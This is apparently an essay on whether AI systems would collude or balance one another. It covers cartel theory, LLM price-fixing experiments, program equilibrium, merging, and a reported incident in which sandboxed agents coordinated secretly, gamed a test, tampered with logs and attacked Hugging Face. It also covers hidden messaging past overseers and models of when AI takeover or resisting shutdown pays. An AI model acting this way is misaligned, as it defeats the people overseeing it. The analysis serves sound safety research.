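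### What holds a cartel together

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product, and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the firms charge what a monopolist would, they make a total profit of M each period and each gets M/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and gets almost M. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. With a discount factor of δ, staying in the cartel is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth M. Staying is at least as good when

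(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M.

Dividing both sides by M and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Firms can sustain a cartel only if they value future profit enough. Their discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period, must be at least 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Suppose the cartel earns 100 a period and the discount factor is 0.8. Each of two firms gets 50 a period, which is worth 250 today, so neither cheats for a one-time gain of 100. Each of ten firms gets only 10 a period, which is worth 50 today, so all of them would rather cheat. This supports the case for having many AI developers, because adding members to a cartel reduces each one's share of the profit, while any member could still take the whole market by cheating.

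AI systems could weaken this protection by responding faster. A period in the model is the time the other firms take to notice a price cut and retaliate. Suppose a firm values profit a year from now at 90 per cent of the same profit today. If its rivals need a year to respond, δ is 0.9 and the cartel can have up to ten members. If they respond within a month, δ is the twelfth root of 0.9, or about 0.991, and the cartel can have up to 114 members. If they respond within a day, it can have more than 3,000.

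### Pricing experiments

A cartel could last under the condition, but one might never form. Ordinary competition can also continue forever, since a firm that expects its rivals to charge low prices has no reason to charge a high one. Human firms usually have to talk to each other to move from competition to a cartel.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment with simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. They still learned to charge more than competing firms would, as Idowu and colleagues note. In markets with two programs, they captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. With three programs the figure was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut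 its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

The discount factor in that experiment was 0.95, high enough to sustain a cartel of twenty in the simple model. Adding programs therefore probably reduced collusion more by making it harder to learn than by making cheating more attractive. Learning was already slow, taking hundreds of thousands of rounds.

Language models can collude with almost no practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in a similar market. Each copy saw past prices and sales and its own earlier notes. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. A reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales lowered prices, but they stayed above that level.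 The copies' notes often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. Both sellers used the same model and no newcomer could enter the market, so the experiment is weaker evidence about systems from different developers.

More recent models have colluded openly. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which agents manage competing vending machines and can email one another. In February 2026 the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited its competitors into fixing prices. The model was still trying to beat them, and it steered them towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs had told each agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and some of what the model wrote suggests it knew it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real business with ordinary instructions.

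The systems in these experiments colluded to make money for whoever ran them. Competition authorities could respond by fining the owners, as they did with the truck makers. Fines would be much less useful if AI systems also colluded against their owners.

### Agents that can read one another

The threat of a price war keeps a cartel together only because its members expect to go on dealing with each other. But two AI systems deciding whether to hide a serious crime or join a takeover might face the choice only once.

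Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards either one for reporting the other. If both keep quiet about misconduct, each gets 2. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If both report, each gets 0. Each system does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so the company learns about the misconduct. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to study AI systems that are supposed to challenge or evaluate one another. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the company wants to prevent the two players from cooperating.

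*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that the players can escape the dilemma if computer programs act for them and each program can read the other's text. Each player can submit a program that keeps quiet if the two texts are identical and reports if they differ. If both submit this program, both programs keep quiet and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, that player gets at most 0, because the other program will report it. Neither player can therefore gain by changing its program, even though they play only once and have no court to enforce a deal.

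Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, was thinking of software that bids or trades for people on the internet. He proved that the same method works for any number of players. It can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff, because the other programs can do this to any player that submits a different program. Programs that read each other can therefore reach agreements that firms can normally sustain only through repeated dealings.

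Checking for identical text is a fragile way to do this. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other stop cooperating, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A more robust program keeps quiet only if it can find a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will keep quiet too. When two of these programs meet, both find such a proof and keep quiet, provided they can search through long enough proofs. Each proof seems to depend on the other, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. No opponent can exploit such a program, because it keeps quiet only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

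Language models can already write programs for games in which each program can read its opponents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among the programs that models submitted.

Real AI systems would seldom know everything about each other, so Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial knowledge. They varied how much each of eight short programs could learn about its opponent's identity, from nothing to everything. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with before cooperating. They then simulated populations in which programs that scored higher became more common.

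Collusion appeared suddenly as the programs learned more about one another. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure and could remove 47 per cent of their uncertainty, every stable outcome was mutual betrayal. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50 per cent sure began cooperating fully when they could remove 14 per cent of their uncertainty by observing behaviour, or 7 per cent by comparing code. Programs that needed certainty cooperated fully only when they knew everything. If more complex systems behave the same way, small increases in what they know about one another might have little effect until one more increase makes collusion possible.

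The exact thresholds mean little outside the experiment, because they depend on which eight programs the researchers chose. They also depend partly on an assumption about proofs that nobody knows how to settle. Under the opposite assumption, programs that knew a great deal about each other still cooperated, but there was no single threshold.

Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that playing AI systems off against each other will stop working once they can reason about one another's code. In his example, people ask one superintelligence to design microscopic machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants only staples and the checker only paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves a design that would let the designer take over. A checker that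 can verify this commitment has a strong reason to approve the design. People could not make a similar deal with either system, because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Yudkowsky therefore expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

This argument depends largely on how much the AI systems could gain. A plot with a one in ten chance of winning a system half the universe would be worth, on average, 5 per cent of the universe to it. The rewards in Brin's scheme, which would go to AI systems that expose each other, would have to compete with that expected gain, though a failed plot could also be very bad for the checker. People could promise the checker a share of the universe too, but it would have to believe they would deliver it.

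### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer who has written about AI for decades, described an even closer form of cooperation in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post. Two corporations that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to keep managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems better than it suits corporations, because two systems could build a third to pursue a combination of their goals.

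Suppose two equally strong AI systems want different things, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the resources they were fighting over. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining four-fifths, so war is worth 40 percent of the original resources to each. Merging into one system that gave half of the resources to each goal would be worth 50 percent to each. Both therefore do better by merging, and nothing in the calculation requires them to leave anything for people.

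In a later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that if AI systems could merge, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson's hope that people could live like pensioners under the law AI systems used with one another would then be futile. Dai also argued that some safety measures would put an AI system at a disadvantage. For example, a system that lets people shut it down probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so it would miss the benefits.

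The second conclusion seems stronger than the first. Merging removes conflict only between the systems that merge. If ten systems became three, the three would still need a way to settle disputes, which might be law. But a system that accepted human control would be a poor partner for any of them, and developers under competitive pressure might notice this and loosen that control.

### What could prevent a deal

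An AI system might show its partner one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this can make the agreements described above unstable. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players betray each other. Two superintelligences would therefore need to verify what code each machine was running, and each would have reason to distrust hardware that the other controlled.

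Even genuine code might not help much. The programs in these experiments are short sets of explicit instructions, whereas a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet work out its goals or intentions from them. A superintelligence might interpret those numbers much better than people can. Duclaux and colleagues expect that the tools researchers are developing to understand neural networks will also help AI systems reason about one another. Research that lets people check an AI system's goals could therefore also help other AI systems decide whether to trust it.

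Two AI systems might be able to merge without reading each other's code. They could jointly build the merged system at a site both could watch, then hand over their resources to it in small instalments. If each handed over 1 per cent at a time, neither would risk much more than 1 per cent by going first. But people would notice this much more easily than a secret exchange of code.

Even AI systems that trusted each other would have to agree on terms. In the merger example, war is worth 0.8 times a system's chance of winning. If each system thought its own chance was 60 per cent, each would demand at least 0.48 of the resources, and they could still share them. If each thought its chance was 70 per cent, each would demand at least 0.56, and no division would satisfy both. Systems that could measure each other's strength accurately would rarely disagree this much, but each would have a reason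 to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share.

Rival systems could harm people as much by failing to agree as by agreeing. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) calls a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between AI systems an existential risk, and argues that aligning the systems would not be enough to remove it. Two systems that faithfully served hostile governments could still start a war that neither government wanted.

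### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents cooperated even though their developer, OpenAI, meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing how well they could break into computer systems and had put each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face.

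*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some agents even ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational if each agent cared only about its own result.

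That leaves about 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack. Some may have been busy with other work or never have seen the plans, so their absence doesn't mean they objected. At least one agent did object. It recognised that another agent had probably uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious and refused to take part. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for its name so that people could honour the agent.

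Refusing to join an attack does not stop it. With 1,200 independent witnesses, a warning would have been almost certain even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of alerting a person. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If none of the agents had alerted anybody by then, either almost none was willing to or they had no way of reaching a person. A developer could fairly easily fix the lack of access by giving every agent a direct way to contact a human supervisor.

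These agents came from one developer, were working on the same test, and lost nothing when another agent succeeded, so the incident is poor evidence that one company's AI system would join a competitor's in an attack. It is better evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to, and that running them separately does not make them independent. Both findings matter for any plan that relies on copies of one model to police each other.

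The outside investigation was also small. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Some readers still criticised the company for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

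### Failing together without agreeing

AI systems could also fail at the same time without communicating. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives this as a reason not to rely on a balance of power among AI systems. People differ enormously from one another, but AI developers use similar methods to train their systems and give them acceptable goals. A hidden flaw in one of those methods could affect many systems.

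Suppose three AI systems check the same piece of work, and each misses a dangerous fault 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If instead half of each system's failures come from a shared flaw that makes all three fail together, they all miss it about 5 per cent of the time, which is fifty times as often. Adding more checkers with the same flaw hardly helps. Ten of them would still all miss the fault about 5 per cent of the time, whereas ten independent checkers would all miss it once in ten billion times.

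Copies of one model would presumably share nearly all of their flaws. A million copies would provide a great deal of labour, but perhaps they would all agree on whether a plan was acceptable.

Testers can measure some of this overlap by planting faults. Suppose two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same faults. If they shared half of their failures and the rest were independent, both would miss about 53. A company could then choose a pair with little overlap, even if neither checker was the best available. But planted faults reveal only the kinds of failure that testers have thought of. Duclaux and colleagues add that testing deters bad behaviour only if a system cannot tell a test from real use, and some models already can.

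Collusion and correlated failure also reinforce each other. Two systems with the same training are more likely to make the same mistakes, and each can predict the other's behaviour from its own. A system may therefore be able to predict that its checker won't report it, knowing only that the checker comes from the same family of models.

### Remedies from competition law

Competition authorities have had the most success against secret cartels by turning their members against each other. The first member to confess usually escapes punishment, while the others pay fines. MAN, which revealed a cartel of truck makers, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

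Such a rule, called leniency, makes cartel members afraid of each other. Suppose a member gains 50 if the cartel stays secret and loses 100 if anyone exposes it. If no partner confesses, the authorities still have a 20 per cent chance of finding the cartel, so keeping quiet is worth 40 − 20 = 20 on average. A member that confesses first pays nothing and gains nothing. If the probability that any partner confesses first is q, keeping quiet is worth 20(1 − q) − 100q, which is below zero when q is above one in six. With nine partners, q passes that threshold if each has an independent chance of just over 2 per cent of confessing first. Paying the first informer 10 would lower the threshold to one in twelve.

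Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules for AI agents. The first agent to report a secret arrangement would escape penalties and keep its rewards, and later informers would get less. Developers could also add agents whose only task is to expose the others. Immunity would matter only to an agent that wanted to avoid the penalty, but developers could train some agents to want that.

Leniency would work badly on agents that could predict each other. If a cartel consisted of copies of one model, a copy that decided to keep quiet could expect the others to do the same, so q would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero for systems that could read each other's code and verify that none would confess. Leniency therefore has the best chance with AI systems that come from different developers and know little about one another.

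Authorities already limit what competitors know about one another. They often recommend sealed bids for public contracts, because a cartel member can then undercut the agreed price without the others noticing until it has won. When container shipping companies seemed to be signalling price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing prices they did not intend to be binding. The developer of an AI that checks other systems' work could similarly hide which system produced the work and erase the checker's memory after each task. Human inspectors could still examine both systems.

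The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to enforce such limits, since the agents found a way to communicate from separate sandboxes. Idowu and colleagues also cite research in which language models hid messages in ordinary-looking text and an overseer could not detect them. Keeping AI systems apart would require much better security than OpenAI had in July 2026, and more capable systems would probably find more ways around it.

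Another remedy is to bring in an outsider. Before 2012, the three main French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans that would have taken customers from their expensive ones. When Free Mobile entered the market as a fourth operator, all three launched cheaper brands to compete. A checker from a different developer, with different training, might disrupt an arrangement among similar AI systems in the same way, and would be less likely to share their flaws. Cartels normally try to recruit or exclude newcomers, so someone other than the existing systems would have to choose the outsider.

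Penalties can also work if collusion leaves a visible trace. In a 2024 simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs colluded, but collusion fell almost to zero as the researchers increased a penalty on any program whose price exceeded the market average. A high price is easy to see, but an AI checker that deliberately overlooks a fault looks the same as one that missed it by accident.

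Investigators of a human cartel can usually trace a decision to a particular manager. Tracing a collusive decision to part of a neural network, or to a stage of its training, is much harder. The model's owner can also change it slightly and release it under a new name with no record of collusion. Competition authorities would have to decide how different a model must be before it counts as new, and there is no agreed way to do this.

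They would also have to distinguish collusion from the useful cooperation that makes up most dealings between AI systems. Suppose one exchange in a thousand is collusive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it would flag 90 collusive and 999 innocent, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. If rewards depended on the number of alarms, an AI system would have a reason to accuse innocent rivals, so someone would have to check the evidence before rewarding an accusation.

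## Whether a balance among AI systems would protect people

If several superintelligent systems hold one another in check so that none can conquer the rest, they are safer from one another. But this balance protects people only if at least one powerful system has a reason to defend them. Some of the systems might be loyal to people, but it is also possible that none would be.

### Good AI against bad AI

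Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that "smarter, good AIs" would take down any badly behaved system, much as police and armies deal with violent people. He wanted developers to share their models as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and people with bad intentions would always lag behind.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one if anyone could download a powerful AI system. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. When asked how well that was going, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. With that answer he conceded much of the objection. American police nearly always stop a gunman, but often only after he has killed people, and stopping an attacker afterwards would do little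 good if one attack could kill millions.

Publishing a model also gives everybody the same model on the same day. The good side would then be ahead only if it had more computers or used them better. It may well be ahead, since large companies and governments own most of the world's computing power, but that lead would have little to do with openness.

LeCun has since left Meta and still holds this view. In a 2026 talk at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people had greatly overstated the dangers of open AI. He is confident partly because he thinks language models can invent new things only in mathematics and programming, and that human-level AI is more than two or three years away. But in the TIME interview he accepted that "future systems are a different story", so his reassurance about weak systems is little guide to a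 fight between superintelligent ones.

He described the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI", which doesn't specify whom the good system serves. A system loyal to its owner would protect that owner, and people with no powerful system of their own would depend on the owners' goodwill or on laws the owners obeyed. Amodei compares AI systems that follow any instructions to a country of mercenaries, which a terrorist or a dictator might use.

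### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gives a more precise reason to think loyal systems could compete with disloyal ones. His post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

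Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI can use any strategy that a misaligned AI with the same resources could use to gain influence over the long-term future. If a misaligned system controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest through aligned systems, the people can be treated as 99 groups, each with as much as the misaligned system. If every group can match that system's strategy, each should end up with about as much influence as it does, so people keep about 99 per cent. The argument does not require people to outwit the misaligned system or know its goals.

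A misaligned system can reinvest everything it earns, while loyal systems must spend some of their resources keeping people fed, housed and supplied with clean air. This disadvantage may be small. Suppose resources grow by 20 per cent a year, the misaligned system starts with 1 unit, and the loyal systems start with 99 and spend 5 a year on people. Setting aside 25 units would cover that spending forever, because 20 per cent of 25 is 5. The other 74 units would grow as fast as the misaligned system's, so the loyal systems' share would fall only slightly, from 99 per cent to about 98.7 per cent.

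The same needs would matter much more if the two sides started with equal resources. With 50 units each, the loyal side would have only 25 left to grow after providing for people, and its share would fall towards a third. Luxury consumption that rose with income would be more dangerous than fixed needs. If people always consumed half of what their resources earned, those resources would grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, and the misaligned system, starting with 1 per cent of the total, would catch up in about 53 years.

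Christiano accepts that systems that care more about the distant future may gain influence at the expense of people who care less. He considers this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to a misaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time, so that their share shrinks even though no one has defeated them.

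Dai objects more fundamentally that a system that defers to people will repeat their mistakes. An owner may forbid a subtle plan because they can't follow it, while a misaligned rival has no owner to stop it. Christiano answers that a loyal system should do what its owner would want after careful thought, such as gaining influence that the owner still controls. But Dai points out that such a system might ignore an order to shut down if it believed the owner would later regret giving it.

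There seems to be a trade-off between human control and speed, because the more a system waits for instructions, the more easily a faster rival can exploit the delay. If a loyal system needed an hour to get each decision approved and its rival took a second, the rival could make 3,600 decisions in that hour. Armies deal with a similar problem by giving soldiers standing orders about when they may fire. People could give loyal systems similar orders, but they would have to foresee the situations in which the orders would apply.

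### When attack is easier than defence

Some strategies are useful only to a system that doesn't care about people. A misaligned system could release a lethal biological virus without endangering itself. A loyal system could destroy the attacker's computers in return, but it couldn't undo the deaths. This is a more serious problem for the strategy-stealing assumption than the price of food, because even a loyal side with 99 per cent of the resources could fail to keep the people it was defending alive.

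*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's explanation of why biology favours attackers. A disease spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly.

Design was a small part of the work of producing Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain became the first Western country to authorise a Covid vaccine in December, after nearly eleven months spent mostly on testing and manufacturing. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. During such a wait, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow from a hundred cases to more than a hundred million in two months.

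Loyal systems could do much more before an attack than after it. They could help filter the air in public buildings, stockpile masks and screen orders for synthetic DNA, all of which would work against many diseases that nobody has designed yet. Software is also easier to defend than the human body, because a company can repair every copy of a faulty program within days, and there is no similar way to fix a weakness in everyone's lungs. Naam's optimism about defenders in the long run is therefore more convincing for computer networks than for biology.

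An advantage in attack would also make threats profitable. Suppose a misaligned system with 1 per cent of the world's resources threatened an attack that had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. People who cared only about the average outcome would rather give up 9 per cent of the world's resources than risk the attack, so the system could increase its share tenfold without attacking. But people would have reason to doubt the threat if the loyal systems were sure to destroy the system for carrying it out. This deterrent works only if the loyal systems can identify the attacker and the attacker values its own survival.

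### A balance that leaves people out

If none of the powerful systems were loyal, nobody would offer people that protection. Amodei doesn't think general arguments show that misalignment is inevitable or even probable. He says models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, rather than pursuing the one narrow goal that pessimists tend to assume. He still considers misalignment a real risk, and a shared flaw in training could affect all the leading systems.

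Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora and a director of OpenAI, asked on Twitter for the best arguments against a future in which many people had strong AI and a balance of power let the law keep order. Yudkowsky replied that there would be a balance of power among superintelligences, "but not with us in it", because those able to verify one another's commitments, or to build new systems they all trusted, would form a natural coalition without humans.

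D'Angelo compared the superintelligences to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a professional language and deal with one another far more often than with any one client, but the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers could not casually exterminate everybody else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building at least one AI system with the same scruples was the alignment problem.

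They also disagreed about whether such a coalition would have a reason to kill people. Yudkowsky suggested that people might build a superintelligence to compete with the existing ones, that the coalition might boil the oceans by using them to cool fusion plants, or that it might want the atoms in people's bodies. D'Angelo thought it would be easier to stop people from building AI than to kill them all. He said that he might kill an ant in his house but wouldn't waste time hunting every ant outside. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because construction crews often destroy anthills without any hostility toward ants.

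His better argument is that a system with that much power could probably preserve humanity easily. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so systems that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone. Yudkowsky accepts that a system that cared about people even slightly could keep them happy with a trivial share of its resources, but he doubts that anybody knows how to build one that cares in the right way.

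Having several systems might help, because perhaps only one of them would need to care about people. If each of ten systems had an independent 10 per cent chance of caring a little, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent. Shared training could make the systems so alike that the chance was close to 10 per cent. The caring system would also need enough power to bargain with the others, and it would have to do so before they had built anything in space, when Earth was their only source of materials and sparing it would require a large sacrifice.

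### Peoples outside a balance of power

From November 1884 to February 1885, representatives of fourteen states met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new territorial claims in Africa. Several of these states had recently fought each other, including France and Germany, and Russia and the Ottoman Empire. No African state took part. European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. Their rivalry sped up the conquest because each government feared another would claim a region first.

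Many African rulers signed treaties that did not protect them. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, signed a mining agreement with agents of the businessman Cecil Rhodes. He soon decided they had misled him, and his envoys took his complaint to Queen Victoria, but Rhodes's company invaded his kingdom in 1893.

A large European state could suffer the same fate. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Each feared that the others would gain too much. Sharing out Polish land kept them roughly equal without a war among themselves, so the balance among them helped to destroy Poland.

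Ethiopia kept its independence by making itself too hard to conquer. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from competing European powers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river valley, since each preferred an independent Siam to one that the other controlled. Siam still had to surrender Laos and other territory on its borders.

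These survivors could resist an invasion, or held land that each neighbour mainly wanted to keep from the other. But the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between rivals, were more likely than other states to lose their independence. Even Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed in 1839, spent most of the First World War under German occupation. It recovered because Britain and other powers fought on its side and won.

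Two neighbours have reason to leave a buffer state alone if dividing it would raise the risk of war between them enough to outweigh the gain. Suppose each would gain 5 from dividing it but lose 100 in a war with the other. Dividing it would then leave both worse off on average if their new shared border raised the chance of war by more than 5 percentage points. Superintelligent systems that could verify one another's promises might face a much smaller increase. People in Siam's position, as a buffer between such systems, might then be less safe, because the systems could divide the buffer with less risk of war.

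People could also try what Ethiopia did under Menelik II and get weapons from one rival to use against another. A misaligned system might well supply them, for the same reasons that European governments supplied Menelik, as long as people could still hinder its competitors. People could do that while they ran the power stations and chip factories, but they would have much less to offer an ally once machines ran those.

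### Giving AI systems a stake in the rules

Since 1945, states have rarely conquered other states outright, and Fazal attributes this partly to an international norm against conquest. Weak states benefit from this norm even though they could never enforce it alone. Salib and Goldstein hope that shared law could protect people in a similar way if AI systems had enough to lose by breaking it.

"AI Rights for Human Safety", by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, models a game in which humans and AI systems attack each other unless trade makes peace worth more. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that make trade possible. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would do little to prevent conflict. Contract and property rights, which corporations already have, would let AI systems profit from dealing with people. The proposal is meant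 to protect people and doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how large an AI system's stake in peace would have to be to keep it from taking over. A system that cooperates earns r in each period until people shut it down, which they do with probability p per period. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth r/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Taking over costs C once and earns the system r in every period from the next one on, so it is worth δr/(1 − δ) − C.

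In Saklakov's model, an AI system earns r per period, and taking over costs it C. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50r to the system and taking over is worth 99r − C, so it takes over unless C is more than about 49 periods' earnings. Saklakov also argues that stable peace is impossible if the system loses nothing by fighting, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first.

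Saklakov's model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown and there were no other downside, the system would attack only if its chance of success were above about 51 per cent. Rival systems that opposed it could push its chances below that level, but Saklakov leaves open whether they would oppose it or join it.

If the probability of shutdown fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, cooperating would be worth about 91r, and a loss of little more than 8r would be enough to prevent a takeover. In this model, a legal right not to be shut down without good cause could therefore do much to prevent conflict, even without any trade. But people would have to give up much of their ability to stop a system that turned out to be dangerous, and the system would have to believe that they would honour that right.

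### Why bargaining could fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why people and AI systems might fight anyway. He limits his argument to systems of roughly human power, because a far stronger system would have as little need to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. His analysis therefore applies mainly to the years before superintelligence, when people would still be strong enough to help write the rules.

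Suppose A would win a war with probability p and that war would destroy a fraction d of the resources in dispute. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any share above p(1 − d), and B will concede any share up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both. The width of this range is always d, so the two sides have more room to agree when war is more destructive.

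Bargaining between people and AI systems, like bargaining between two AI systems over a merger, fails if both sides are too optimistic about winning a war. Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how a system would do in a war, there have been no earlier wars between people and AI systems to learn from, and each side would have reasons to bluff. Some people may also feel certain of winning because they assume an AI system will always be a docile tool.

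Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are changing. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it did not want to face a nuclear-armed Iraq later. AI systems may improve much faster than any state has armed itself, sometimes in sudden jumps.

Suppose people and an AI system divide 100 units in each of two rounds. War in the first round would destroy a fifth of the 200 units, and the winner would keep the remaining 160. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so they can expect 128 from war. By the second round their chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. Fighting then would bring them an expected 16 units, 20 per cent of the remaining 80, so the system could hold them to that amount. Even if the system gave them all 100 units in the first round, peace would bring them only 116, which is less than the 128 they can expect from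 war, so they attack in the first round.

A deal that gave people 140 units over the two rounds would be better than war for both sides, since the system would get 60 instead of an expected 32. But the system would have to leave people 40 units in the second round, and by then it would get 64 by fighting instead of the promised 60. Peace would be possible without trust if people's chance of winning fell no lower than 35 per cent. The example supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how quickly AI systems improve. It also shows that the most important subjects would be the hardest to negotiate, because an agreement to accept an off-switch or to allow self-improvement changes who would win the next dispute.

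Goldstein's other worry is that a war might have no natural stopping point. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each side has cities and bodies to protect. An AI system may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. In this example, a side should therefore limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without familiar limits to rely on, neither side may be that confident.

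Goldstein suggests creating such limits deliberately. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 that the nuclear powers publish lists of which city they would destroy in return for which, and people could similarly match each human city with a group of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could centre on its borders. This might make a war easier to limit, but it would also speed up the shift in power that he fears, by giving the systems a base that people did not control.

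### Systems that copy themselves

Rights and political checks usually rest on the assumption that individuals can't multiply at will. Goldstein suggests that letting AI systems take part in democratic politics might reduce the risk of war, because democracies seldom fight one another. But if each copy of an AI system had a vote, a single system that doubled its copies every week would have more than 50 million votes after 26 weeks and could then change the constitution legally.

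A firm can set up as many subsidiaries as it likes, but competition authorities usually treat those under common control as one business. A law could likewise give all copies of an AI system under common control one vote and one limit on what they may own. However, officials would have to know which copies were under common control, and copies with the same goals could cooperate closely without anyone controlling them all.

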